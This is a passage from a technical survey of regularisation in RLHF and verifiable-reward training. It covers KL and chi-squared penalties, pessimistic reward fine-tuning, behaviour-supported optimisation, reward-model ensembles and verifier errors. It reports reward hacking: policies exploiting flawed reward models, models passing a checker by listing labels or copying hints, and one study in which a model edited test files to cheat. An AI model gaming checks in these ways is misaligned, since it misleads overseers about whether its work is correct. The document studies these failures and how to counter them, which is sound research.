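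Both penalties prevented the collapse. The difference between them, 0.13, is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so it is only slight evidence that chi-squared divergence works better. But performance was less sensitive to the choice of weight with the chi-squared penalty.

In the other environments, what the penalty compared often mattered more than the choice of divergence. An insulin policy can stay close to the usual doses at every step and still let a patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. With either divergence, penalising differences in doses did no better than the reference policy, but penalising differences in the situations the policy reached as well as its doses produced large improvements. Chi-squared divergence did much better than KL in the grid world, but KL gave the best pandemic result. For a chatbot that writes a single response,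 comparing actions and comparing outcomes are equivalent, though this may not hold for agents that use tools over many steps. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition with a method that optimises for the worst case.

### When a small KL divergence is enough

Huang and colleagues assume bounded rewards, and that assumption gives defenders of the KL penalty a reply. Pinsker's inequality, which Wahi used to limit the reward model's overestimates, also limits the loss of true reward. If the true reward lies between 0 and R, then

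$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi_{\text{ref}})-R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

The policy that raises one response's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 0.01 can lose at most 0.01R, because the other 99 per cent of its output has hardly changed. This formula gives a looser bound of 0.27R. An average error of 32 would require the reward model to overrate that response by about 3,200. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the coefficient of 100,001 therefore makes a nearly harmless change look very harmful.

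The reply works only near the reference policy. At 2 nats the formula already allows a loss of R, the whole range of the reward, and the KL-penalised policy that usually gave the bad rare response was 7.1 nats away. The bound from Pinsker's inequality also does not depend on the reward model's accuracy, so collecting more comparisons does not improve it, whereas the coverage bound tightens as ε falls.

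A stricter measure can also over-correct more, as the last two rows of the four-response results show. Suppose a policy always gives a good response that the reference policy produces once in a million times. At β = 0.05 the KL penalty is 0.69, while $(\beta/2)C^\pi$ is 25,000. Less extreme policies can have the same problem. The coefficient $C^\pi$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so it exceeds 22,000 at 10 nats. With ε = 0.1, the coverage bound then allows an average error of 15, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet Sun and colleagues' PPO policies had their highest win rates at around 10 to 24 nats.

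Such caution is justified if a reward model learns nothing about the responses missing from its data, but real reward models generalise to some extent. The policy that always makes the same 20 arbitrary choices of style has a coefficient of about a million, yet a reward model that ignores style is just as accurate on that policy's responses as on the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues' coefficient can allow for this, because it depends on which errors the class of reward models can make. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier guarantees use tighter measures of this kind, which their own proof does not seem to allow. But Liu and colleagues define their coefficient in terms of the true reward, so nobody can calculate it for a real reward model.

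## When the penalty excludes good policies

A KL penalty is milder than a chi-squared penalty, but both apply to every change in the policy's behaviour, including changes that the reward model scores accurately. If the penalty on such a change is larger than the improvement, training will not make the change.

### How a harmless habit becomes expensive

Because PPO's penalty applies at every token, a recurring behaviour that affects many tokens can incur a far larger penalty than a single decision that improves the response by the same amount.

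Suppose readers prefer plain words to technical ones, and the reward model has learned this correctly. An answer has 30 places where either kind of word would fit, and at each of them the reference policy chooses the plain word 20 per cent of the time. Each plain word adds 1/30 of a point to the reward, so an answer that uses plain words in all 30 places scores 1 point more than one that uses none.

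A policy that always chooses the plain word raises the average reward by 0.8. Its log-ratio is ln 5, or 1.61, at each of the 30 places, so its KL divergence is 48.3 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 2.4, three times the gain in reward. The policy that maximises the penalised objective chooses the plain word only 33 per cent of the time and raises the average reward by 0.13.

Now suppose that a whole point of reward depends on a single choice, such as opening with the conclusion, which the reference policy also does 20 per cent of the time. Always doing this again raises the average reward by 0.8, but the penalty is only 0.08, so the optimal policy does it almost every time. The reward model is equally accurate about both changes, yet training captures nearly all of this improvement and about a sixth of the previous one.

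The KL penalty for a habit depends on how consistently the reference policy keeps to it. Language models tend to continue in the style they have started. If the first plain word raises the reference probability of each later one to 60 per cent, the penalty for a wholly plain answer is 16.4 nats. If the reference policy writes one answer in five in plain words throughout, the penalty for always doing so is only 1.61 nats. The penalty is largest for habits that the reference policy sometimes starts but rarely sustains.

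Changes that don't affect the reward, such as the arbitrary choices of style in an earlier example, also add to the divergence. The optimal policy never makes them, but a trained policy can, and if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, these changes leave less room for real improvements.

The penalty also grows with answer length. For a policy that differs from the reference by 0.1 nats per token, the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.5 for a 100-token answer and 1.5 for a 300-token one. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that PPO produced fairly short responses with a KL penalty and approached the maximum length without one. Some of that difference is welcome, since reward models tend to overrate length, but the penalty can be as large for useful detail as for padding.

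In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the KL term a "uniform penalty" for this reason. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests correcting the reward, which would reduce the need to restrict the policy during training.

### Training a reward model against its own winners

Xu and colleagues take this approach with PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), a step between reward modelling and policy optimisation. PET starts from an ordinary reward model and lowers the scores of the responses that the model scores highest, as long as the model still predicts the labellers' choices.

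Xu and colleagues begin with a contest between a policy and a reward model, like the one that Liu and colleagues used to justify adding a supervised loss to DPO. Training both sides of such a contest is hard because each keeps changing, so Xu and colleagues simplify theirs by allowing only best-of-n policies. For any set of n responses, picking the one that a reward model ranks first earns the highest possible score from that model. The strongest opponent for each reward model is therefore best-of-n with that same model, which needs sampling but no training.

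The contest then reduces to a single minimisation over reward models $r$:

$$\min_r\;\Big[V_r(\pi_{n,r})-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})+w\,L(r)\Big]$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that $r$ gives to a policy's responses, $\pi_{n,r}$ is best-of-n using $r$, and $L(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry prediction loss on the comparisons. Subtracting the reference policy's score matters because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. A large weight $w$ keeps the reward model close to the data, and a small one makes it more pessimistic. The experiments used $w = 10$.

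Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of prompts and comparisons from the dataset.
2. For each prompt, draw n responses from the supervised model and find the one with the highest score.
3. Draw another response from the reference policy, which is the same model with less random sampling.
4. Adjust the reward model to lower the winner's score relative to the reference response, while keeping the prediction loss low.

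For example, suppose the dataset compares only responses A and B, and people prefer B 88 per cent of the time. An ordinary reward model scores B 2 points above A. A third response, E, appears in no comparison, and the model happens to score it 5 points above A. Best-of-n returns E, so PET lowers E's score. This doesn't worsen the model's fit to the data, so E soon falls below B.

B is now the winner, but lowering its score makes the model predict the labels less well. If the reference response is A, the pressure to lower B's score and the pressure to fit the labels balance when B is 1.27 points above A. E has lost nearly 4 points and B has lost 0.73, so the method discounts the response with weak support in the data much more heavily, but it also lowers the score of the good one. With $w$ = 100, B would end up 1.91 points above A.

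### What the theorem covers

Xu and colleagues state a guarantee for best-of-n with the pessimistic reward. They assume that the true reward is among the models that training can choose from and that all scores lie between −R and R. If $w$ grows in proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons N, then with probability at least 1 − δ the result falls short of any other best-of-n policy π by at most a constant times

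$$(1+e^R)^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class of reward models. $C_\pi$ is a coverage coefficient like Liu and colleagues', which depends on the errors that the reward models can make. The guarantee therefore requires coverage of one good policy only, as a pessimistic method should. But it compares best-of-n policies with one another, and has nothing to say about a policy that PPO trains on the same reward.

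The proof also has a gap because it assumes that, among the reward models that fit the data, the chosen one gives the final policy the lowest score. The objective only ensures that the chosen model gives a low score to its own highest-scoring responses. Suppose two reward models fit the data equally well and both give a safe response 0.5. The first gives response X a 1 and response Y a 0, and the second gives X a 0 and Y a 0.9. The objective selects the second model because its highest score is 0.9 rather than 1. The policy then answers Y, which is worth 0 if the first model is right.

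In Liu and colleagues' version, the convexity condition and the KL term together rule this out, since the KL term gives every reward model a unique best policy. Xu and colleagues argue that the KL term only loosens the bound and makes the method too pessimistic. But a looser upper bound does not mean that a method performs worse, and a proof without the KL term would need something to replace it. The case for PET therefore depends mostly on its experiments.

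### PPO with and without the penalty

The main experiments used Reddit summaries, with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models for both the policy and the reward model. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each summary with one written by a person. The supervised model won 25.6 per cent of these comparisons. After PPO the results were:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | KL (nats) |
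|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | β = 0.05 | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | None | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | β = 0.05 | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | None | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a useless policy and the pessimistic one to a good policy. Yet Xu and colleagues found that both models predicted the labellers' choices about equally well. The comparisons could not show which reward was safe to maximise, because the two models differed on responses that the comparisons did not include.

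The last row also shows that a good policy can be far from the reference policy. At β = 0.05, the penalty for a divergence of 114 nats would be 5.7 points of reward, compared with 0.46 for the policy in the first row. This penalty would exclude the distant policy unless its proxy reward were more than 5 points higher than that of the first row's policy.

The pessimistic reward stayed reliable surprisingly far from the policy that generated its fine-tuning samples. During fine-tuning, PET corrected only the winners of best-of-64, a policy about 3.2 nats from the one that generated the samples, so very rare responses almost never came up. PPO could have found and exploited such responses, but its summaries stayed good. The reward model must have generalised from the winners to many responses it never scored during fine-tuning.

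However, the distant policy that the penalty excluded was hardly better than the nearby one it allowed, when judged against human summaries. Over two random seeds, PET with unpenalised PPO won 41.4 ± 0.6 per cent of comparisons, and ordinary penalised PPO won 40.5 ± 0.3 per cent.

Direct comparisons favour PET more clearly. The judge preferred its summaries to those of ordinary penalised PPO 57.2 per cent of the time with both seeds. PET was almost level with DPO, with its summaries preferred 50.1 per cent of the time in the main run and 51.2 ± 1.2 per cent across both seeds. DPO also derives from the KL-penalised objective, so this near-tie is little evidence that KL regularisation in general excluded the best policies.

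Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8 to 36.0 per cent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to excessive pessimism, since the policy is now penalised for uncertainty twice. This is plausible, but the policy also did worse than the one trained on the ordinary reward with the same penalty, even though it moved slightly further from the reference policy. The pessimistic reward therefore seems to have been a worse training signal than the ordinary one near the reference policy. This fits the example above, in which PET also reduced B's well-supported lead.

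Xu and colleagues report only one penalty weight, 0.05. A smaller weight might have harmed the pessimistic policy less, and a tuned weight might have put ordinary PPO ahead. An AI judge also decided every comparison, and it could share some of the reward model's biases. A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that PET removes most of the reward model's bias towards long responses. This makes it less likely that PET wins by encouraging padding, but the judge and the reward model could still share other biases.

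### Best-of-n and film reviews

PET also improved best-of-n on the summarisation task. These are the win rates against human summaries, in per cent:

| n | Ordinary reward | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| 32 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| 64 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| 128 | 34.2 | 36.8 |

(The paper's caption assigns these figures to another dataset, but they match its summarisation results.) Xu and colleagues present the improvement as protection against reward hacking. But with the ordinary reward, the win rate never fell as n grew, so these results show no overoptimisation for PET to prevent. PET seems instead to have made the reward model better at ranking ordinary samples. Its advantage was 9.8 percentage points at n = 16 and only 2.6 at n = 128, where protection should matter more.

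The other task was to continue a film review from the IMDB dataset in a positive tone. The true reward was known because the model that measured positive sentiment also supplied the preference labels. In the main run, PET with unpenalised PPO scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for penalised PPO. Xu and colleagues describe this as a clear margin over every other method.

The appendix gives averages over two seeds of 96.1 ± 2.2 for PET and 95.0 ± 0.0 for DPO. PET's second run must therefore have scored about 93.9, which is below DPO, so PET's lead is within the error. Both PET runs still beat both runs of penalised PPO, which averaged 92.0 ± 0.2, so this simple task provides the better evidence that the penalty held training back.

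### Penalising only unsupported tokens

Dai and colleagues keep the ordinary reward but change the region that the policy may explore. They argue that the region within a given KL divergence of the starting policy has a different shape from the region where the reward model is reliable. A KL limit tight enough to keep the policy away from responses that the reward model scores unreliably also stops it from exploring some that the model scores reliably.

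Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) estimates the reliable area from the reward model's training data. The reward model keeps the part of the original language model that predicts the next token, and learns to imitate the responses in the comparisons while it learns to score them. It outputs a reward for the whole response and a probability $q$ for each token. A token counts as supported if $q$ is above a small threshold, 0.0001 in the experiments.

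The method then changes the values that guide policy optimisation. Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far, and $a$ the next token. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the reward that the policy can expect if it writes $a$ and continues from there. BSPO uses

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } a \text{ is supported}\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, $a'$ is the token after that, and γ discounts later rewards. The top line is the usual formula. The bottom line gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value, so training steers away from it. If all the tokens that a policy writes are supported, its values are exactly what they would have been without the method.

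In the plain-words example, a word with a probability of 20 per cent in the data is supported, so the policy could choose it at all 30 places without penalty. The KL penalty would instead apply to a divergence of 48.3 nats. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, repeated updates keep improving the policy until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

They tested whether support predicts reliability by collecting responses that PPO wrote during training. They paired each response with one from the starting model and checked whether the reward model agreed with a larger gold model about which was better. In three runs, the reward model was right this often:

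| Run | All tokens supported (%) | At least one unsupported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 | 58.1 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| 3 | 74.8 | 59.0 |

The gap is large in every run, but lack of support may not explain all of it. Unsupported responses became more common during training, as the policy also got better at exploiting the reward model. Length could also contribute. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsupported, a 300-token response has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported token, compared with 10 per cent for a 100-token response.

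In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, against reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three, and its gold reward kept rising throughout training. When they ran PPO with several KL weights, its gold reward began to fall at smaller divergences than BSPO reached without a decline. This is evidence that divergence alone was a poor guide to where the reward model would fail.

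A further test used GPT-4o as the judge. The BSPO policy won 58 per cent of comparisons with the starting model halfway through training and 62 per cent by the end. Unpenalised PPO fell from 51 to 47 per cent over the same period. The test did not include PPO with a KL penalty, so it shows that BSPO prevents overoptimisation but not that it does so better than PPO with a well-chosen β.

BSPO also keeps a KL penalty, which the pseudo-code in the appendix subtracts from the reward. Dai and colleagues explain that the two methods are compatible. Their results therefore support relaxing the penalty more than removing it.

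A hard boundary has its own weakness, because the method applies no discount inside it. It would not discourage the exploit in the earlier three-response example, because that exploit is a fairly common answer. A response made entirely of ordinary tokens can also contain a claim that no labeller has judged. The threshold also needs some care. Results were similar between one in a million and one in 10,000, but training improved more slowly with a threshold ten times above or below that range.

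### Replacing the fixed reference

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, still measure distance from the supervised model, but in the reward model's internal representation rather than in token probabilities. The reward model compresses each response to keep information about preferences and discard the rest. Responses that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from the supervised model's responses in this space, while normal RLHF responses stay close.

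They penalise this distance instead of the KL divergence, measuring it as a Mahalanobis distance to account for how widely the supervised model's responses vary in each direction. They prove that the penalty amounts to a pessimistic objective within the representation. A change of format unrelated to preferences should then incur almost no penalty, however many tokens it affects. The method depends on the compression discarding the right information, and a good response of a new kind could still look like an outlier.

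*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the penalty on distance from a reference policy with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the average reward changes as the network's weights change. Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy would lose most of the gain. Their penalty favours flat peaks, however far they are from the reference policy.

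In the instruction-following experiment described earlier, this method had a higher win rate than the tuned KL penalty at all three model sizes. The lead was 1.6 percentage points for the two smaller models and 6.4 for the largest, which won 59.2 per cent of its comparisons. The difference at the largest size suggests that staying near the reference policy hurt performance, but it comes from a single run of the pipeline. The paper proposing the method also warns that a flat peak can be wrong, in which case the method's penalty could encourage reward hacking.

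The harm from a fixed reference seems to vary with the task. In summarisation, resetting the reference policy raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate well above the 68.5 per cent that a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached with a fixed reference. In the instruction-following experiment, resets made little difference to the two smaller models and lowered the largest one's win rate from 52.8 per cent with the ordinary penalty to 49.2 per cent.

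## Training on checkable answers, with and without the penalty

For a maths problem with a known answer, or a program that has to pass tests, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic checker. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An accepted answer typically earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0 or −1.

A learned reward model can become less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses that labellers compared. A program that checks a final answer against the known solution has no training data, so it can be as accurate on a strange response as on an ordinary one. Distance from the reference policy is then a poor guide to the score's reliability, and pessimism gives no reason for a KL penalty if the checker is perfect.

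Real checkers make mistakes, though. Code can pass the tests but fail on inputs they omit, and a maths solution can reach the right number through invalid reasoning. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After training, the models often just listed each example's label, and the checker accepted this because it tested only whether the labels were right. A checker's mistakes stay the same throughout training, but the policy can learn to exploit them.

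### Why two reasoning projects dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes how to train Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, to solve competition maths with long chains of reasoning. It leaves out the KL penalty on the grounds that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, whereas a reasoning model "can diverge significantly from the initial model", so the restriction "is not necessary". The paper's results strengthen this case by showing that the initial model was a poor one to stay near. It scored close to zero on AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, while the trained model scored 50 per cent. The paper deals with reward hacking separately, by rewarding correct final answers instead of using a reward model.

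The penalty also grows with answer length, and reasoning models write very long answers. With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.01, the penalty for a 10,000-token answer is 1, which cancels the reward for a correct answer if rewards range from 0 to 1.

The ablation in *DAPO* adds one change at a time to a GRPO baseline:

| Change | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 30 |
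| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace problems that the model always or never solves | 50 |

The table has no row for the KL penalty, so the results do not show how much removing it contributed. Some of the other changes address problems that RLHF developers used the penalty to control. In early runs, the policy's answers to a problem became nearly identical. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept them more varied, because the old limit let a token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012 in one update. Giving every token equal weight helped discourage gibberish and repetition in very long answers.

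In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary PPO to train pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 problems, without supervised fine-tuning first. They put no KL term in the reward or the loss and gave no bonus for randomness, yet training remained stable. They conclude from their ablations that this simple recipe is "sufficient" for steady improvement, which is a weaker claim than saying the penalty does harm. Their larger model beat a DeepSeek model trained from the same starting point on three benchmarks, with a tenth of the training steps. But the two projects used different algorithms and rewards, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

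Hu and colleagues also write that their minimal reward "leaves no room for potential reward hacking". That is too strong as a general claim about checkers, but it is closer to the truth for the problems they chose. They left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their checker could not assess them reliably.

These results come from full-size language models and are good evidence that training can succeed without a penalty when the checker is nearly always right. They provide much less evidence about what happens when the checker is often wrong.

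### Current practice

In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert lists removing the KL penalty among the common practices for reasoning models. He explains that training runs became longer and rewards became harder to overoptimise, and that removing the penalty lets the policy explore further. Besides Open-Reasoner-Zero, his examples include Mistral's Magistral and Skywork OR-1. He warns that developers may use a technique without reporting it.

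Other researchers have copied the DAPO recipe. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long chains of reasoning, removes the KL term for this reason. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO's objective, without a KL term, in all its reinforcement learning stages. These examples are research projects and open models, and *DAPO* says that the developers of leading reasoning models conceal key details of their training, so the examples are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models of 2026.

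Some developers change the penalty instead of removing it. Lambert notes that the reference policy can be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run, as in the resets described earlier. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) keeps a penalty on distance from the original model but uses it to preserve variety. One option is the forward KL, which penalises a policy for dropping answers that the original model would give.

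A policy trained without the penalty may still stay close to where it started. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original policy in KL even when more distant ones would score as well. The policy learns from its own answers, which it already gives with reasonable probability, so each update is fairly small. The researchers also found that models forget less of their earlier skills when they move less. This tendency provides some of the benefit of a penalty, but it does not help the policy tell a right answer from a wrong one that the checker accepts.

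### When the checker accepts wrong answers

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies such errors in a toy setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplies two whole numbers from 2 to 9. There are 64 problems and 100 possible answers, from 00 to 99. In the main experiment, the checker accepts the right answer to each problem and one wrong answer.

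They vary u, the fraction of problems for which the checker accepts the same wrong answer. At u = 1/64, every problem has its own accepted wrong answer. At u = 1, the checker accepts one wrong answer, such as 17, for every problem. The total number of accepted errors is 64 either way, so an auditor who only counted them would find no difference.

Before reinforcement learning, the model is right 44.1 per cent of the time. On average across the problems, 12.8 per cent of its accepted answers are wrong. In theory, KL-regularised training leaves this share unchanged at any β, because accepted answers earn the same reward whether they are right or wrong, like the exploit and the good response in the earlier three-response example.

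Training without a penalty can change the mix, because the same weights produce the answers to every problem. If training makes 17 more likely on one problem, it tends to become more likely on others too. The algorithm weights each answer by its reward minus the average reward, V. An answer of 17 therefore has a weight of 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where the checker rejects it. If the model is equally likely to answer 17 everywhere, and learning carries over equally between problems, the overall push is proportional to

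$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V$$

When the checker accepts half of all answers, training discourages a wrong answer that the checker accepts on one problem in 64 and encourages one that it accepts on every problem. Li and colleagues treat this as a guide to the direction of change rather than an exact threshold, because other effects in their network are about as large.

These are average results over ten runs without a penalty, using two standard optimisers, Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

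| Training | u | Accepted answers that are wrong (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| Adam | 1/64 | 2.5 | 97.4 |
| Adam | 1 | 16.0 | 84.0 |
| SGD | 1/64 | 5.1 | 92.6 |
| SGD | 1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

In the last row, the policy gets nothing right, yet the checker accepts almost 99 per cent of its answers. The results for Adam at u = 1 are less clear, because the share of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 56 per cent between runs. At three times the learning rate, that share rose by an average of 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the value of u made almost no difference, which confirms that shared weights cause the effect.

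Training without the KL penalty removed most of the wrong answers that the checker accepts. Adding the penalty pulled the model back towards its original mix of right and wrong accepted answers. At u = 1/64 with Adam, raising β from 0 to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The formula for the optimal policy accounts for most of this drop. Even with a tiny β, a policy that keeps the original mix can be right at most 87.2 per cent of the time, because 12.8 per cent of its accepted answers are wrong. A larger β also leaves some probability on answers that the checker rejects.

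The same penalty should help in the SGD run at u = 1, where it would keep the share of accepted answers that are wrong at 12.8 per cent instead of letting it reach 100 per cent. This is a prediction from the formula, because Li and colleagues tested the penalty only with Adam. In general, a penalty helps when the reference policy's accepted answers are more often right than they would be after training without the penalty. The reward can be close to its maximum whether or not a penalty would help, so it cannot be used to tell the two cases apart.

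Repairing the checker may work better than adding a penalty, but the result depends on which errors are removed. In another experiment, the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, plus a different wrong answer for each problem. Either repair removed one error per problem, but accuracy after training was 98.7 per cent when the shared error was removed and 90.9 per cent when the 64 separate ones were. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

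Li and colleagues suggest this could explain conflicting results from larger language models. In a study by Chuyifei Zhang, different programming tasks had different faulty tests, and reinforcement learning did not increase the share of accepted errors. In another study, by Khalifa and colleagues, a model could cheat on any task by editing the test file, and training amplified the cheating. The explanation is still a hypothesis, since no one has estimated u in either case. The toy experiment planted the errors in the model's earlier training, whereas a real policy may have to discover them.

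### A limit on distance that leaves the direction open

Moya and colleagues analyse what a KL penalty can guarantee when a checker accepts some wrong answers but never rejects a right one. Let $p$ be the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and $p_0$ its value under the reference policy. If training starts from the reference policy and follows the exact gradient of $p-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, this objective never falls below its starting value, so

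$$\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;\frac{p-p_0}{\beta}\;\le\;\frac{1-p_0}{\beta}$$

Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in $p_H$, the probability of a wrong answer that the checker accepts:

$$|p_H-p_{H,\text{ref}}|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

Suppose the checker accepts half of the reference policy's answers. At β = 1, the KL divergence is at most 0.5 nats, and the probability of an accepted error can change by at most 50 percentage points. At β = 0.05, the bound on the divergence rises to 10 nats, and the bound on the change in probability exceeds 100 percentage points, so it no longer limits the change. Even a tight bound limits how far the probability of an accepted error can fall as well as how far it can rise.

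No other penalty that uses only the policy, the reference policy and the checker can guarantee that training shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones when the checker accepts both. Suppose the checker accepts two answers, A and B, but only one is right. The rewards, gradients and KL divergences are the same whichever one it is, so training makes the same updates. An update that makes A less likely when A is wrong would therefore also make A less likely if it were right.

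This proof concerns guarantees that must hold in every possible world, and it keeps the reference policy fixed when A and B swap. But developers often train the reference policy on good answers, so its preference for A may be evidence that A is right. The case for the penalty as a form of pessimism relies on this kind of evidence. Moya and colleagues accept that extra knowledge about a task can rule out one of the worlds, and that a penalty may work well on particular tasks.

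Their proposed remedy, projected audit correction, obtains the missing information directly:

1. Check whether some of the accepted answers are really right.
2. Find the change to the policy's weights that would most quickly make the known errors less likely.
3. Remove the part of this change that would affect the overall acceptance rate.
4. Add the rest to the ordinary training update.

The acceptance rate is the probability of a right answer plus the probability of an accepted error. Since the correction does not change this total, any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to right answers, at least for small updates. The formal guarantee requires audits that cover all the accepted errors the policy makes, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the checker's push towards them. In small simulated decision problems, the method reduced accepted errors and increased right answers,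 while accepted errors increased under gradient regularisation.

Moya and colleagues also tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, using an artificial task. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30 per cent right answers, 30 per cent wrong answers that the checker accepted and 40 per cent answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were right. With the correction, 97.2 per cent were right when the audits covered every accepted answer, and 95.2 per cent when they covered a quarter.

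A KL penalty would probably have given a result between these. If the model reproduced its initial mixture on every prompt, half of its accepted answers would be right, and the optimal policy with a small β would be right about half the time. The audits did much better, but they were easy here because a program could work out every correct sequence. They would take far more work on a task where the checker is imperfect because nobody can easily tell which answers are right.

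## Estimating the reward model's uncertainty directly

Audits require someone who can recognise a right answer. It is easier to check whether reward models disagree. If several models trained on the same comparisons score a response very differently, at least one of them is wrong about it, and a method can discount that response without discounting the others. PET, χPO and inference-time pessimism don't do this, because they change the reward model, the divergence and the sampling respectively, without estimating how uncertain each score is.

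### Disagreement between reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried three rules for combining the five scores:

- The mean rule takes the average score.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The variance-penalised rule takes the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the discount.

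Suppose all five models give response A a score of 2, while four give response B a score of 2.5 and one gives it 0. The mean rule scores both responses at 2. The worst-case rule scores A at 2 and B at 0. The variance-penalised rule with λ = 0.5 scores B at 1.5, because the variance of B's scores is 1. The mean rule is not pessimistic, because a policy can still exploit a response that one model badly overrates. The worst-case rule prevents this as long as at least one model does not overrate the response.

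Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a larger gold reward model in place of people. In some runs they reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by about 75 per cent when they were noisy. (The figure in the abstract is "up to 70%".) Neither pessimistic rule showed any overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

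With PPO, however, and without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic ensemble rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty twenty times as strong (β = 0.2), which considerably lowered the final gold score.

Coste and colleagues also found that, during PPO with noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only by about 20 per cent under the variance-penalised rule. This suggests that the mean rule let the policy move towards responses that only some of the models scored highly.

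The experiment favours ensembles, though, because its random label errors have no pattern for all five models to learn. Human labels can contain consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which all five could learn.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human labels. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models, giving 25 per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their mean accuracy in predicting preferences between summaries was 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best-of-16 summary more than half the time.

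Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, including about responses that the other models scored much lower. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed, like that of Coste and colleagues, therefore understates the uncertainty. These are the win rates of best-of-n summaries against the supervised model's summaries, with a larger reward model as the judge:

| Reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
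| Average single model | 85.3 |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3 |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0 |

The mean rule was usually the best or close to it in these tests, and the worst-case rule generally did worse than the others. Much of the benefit seems to have come from averaging out errors rather than from pessimism about disagreement.

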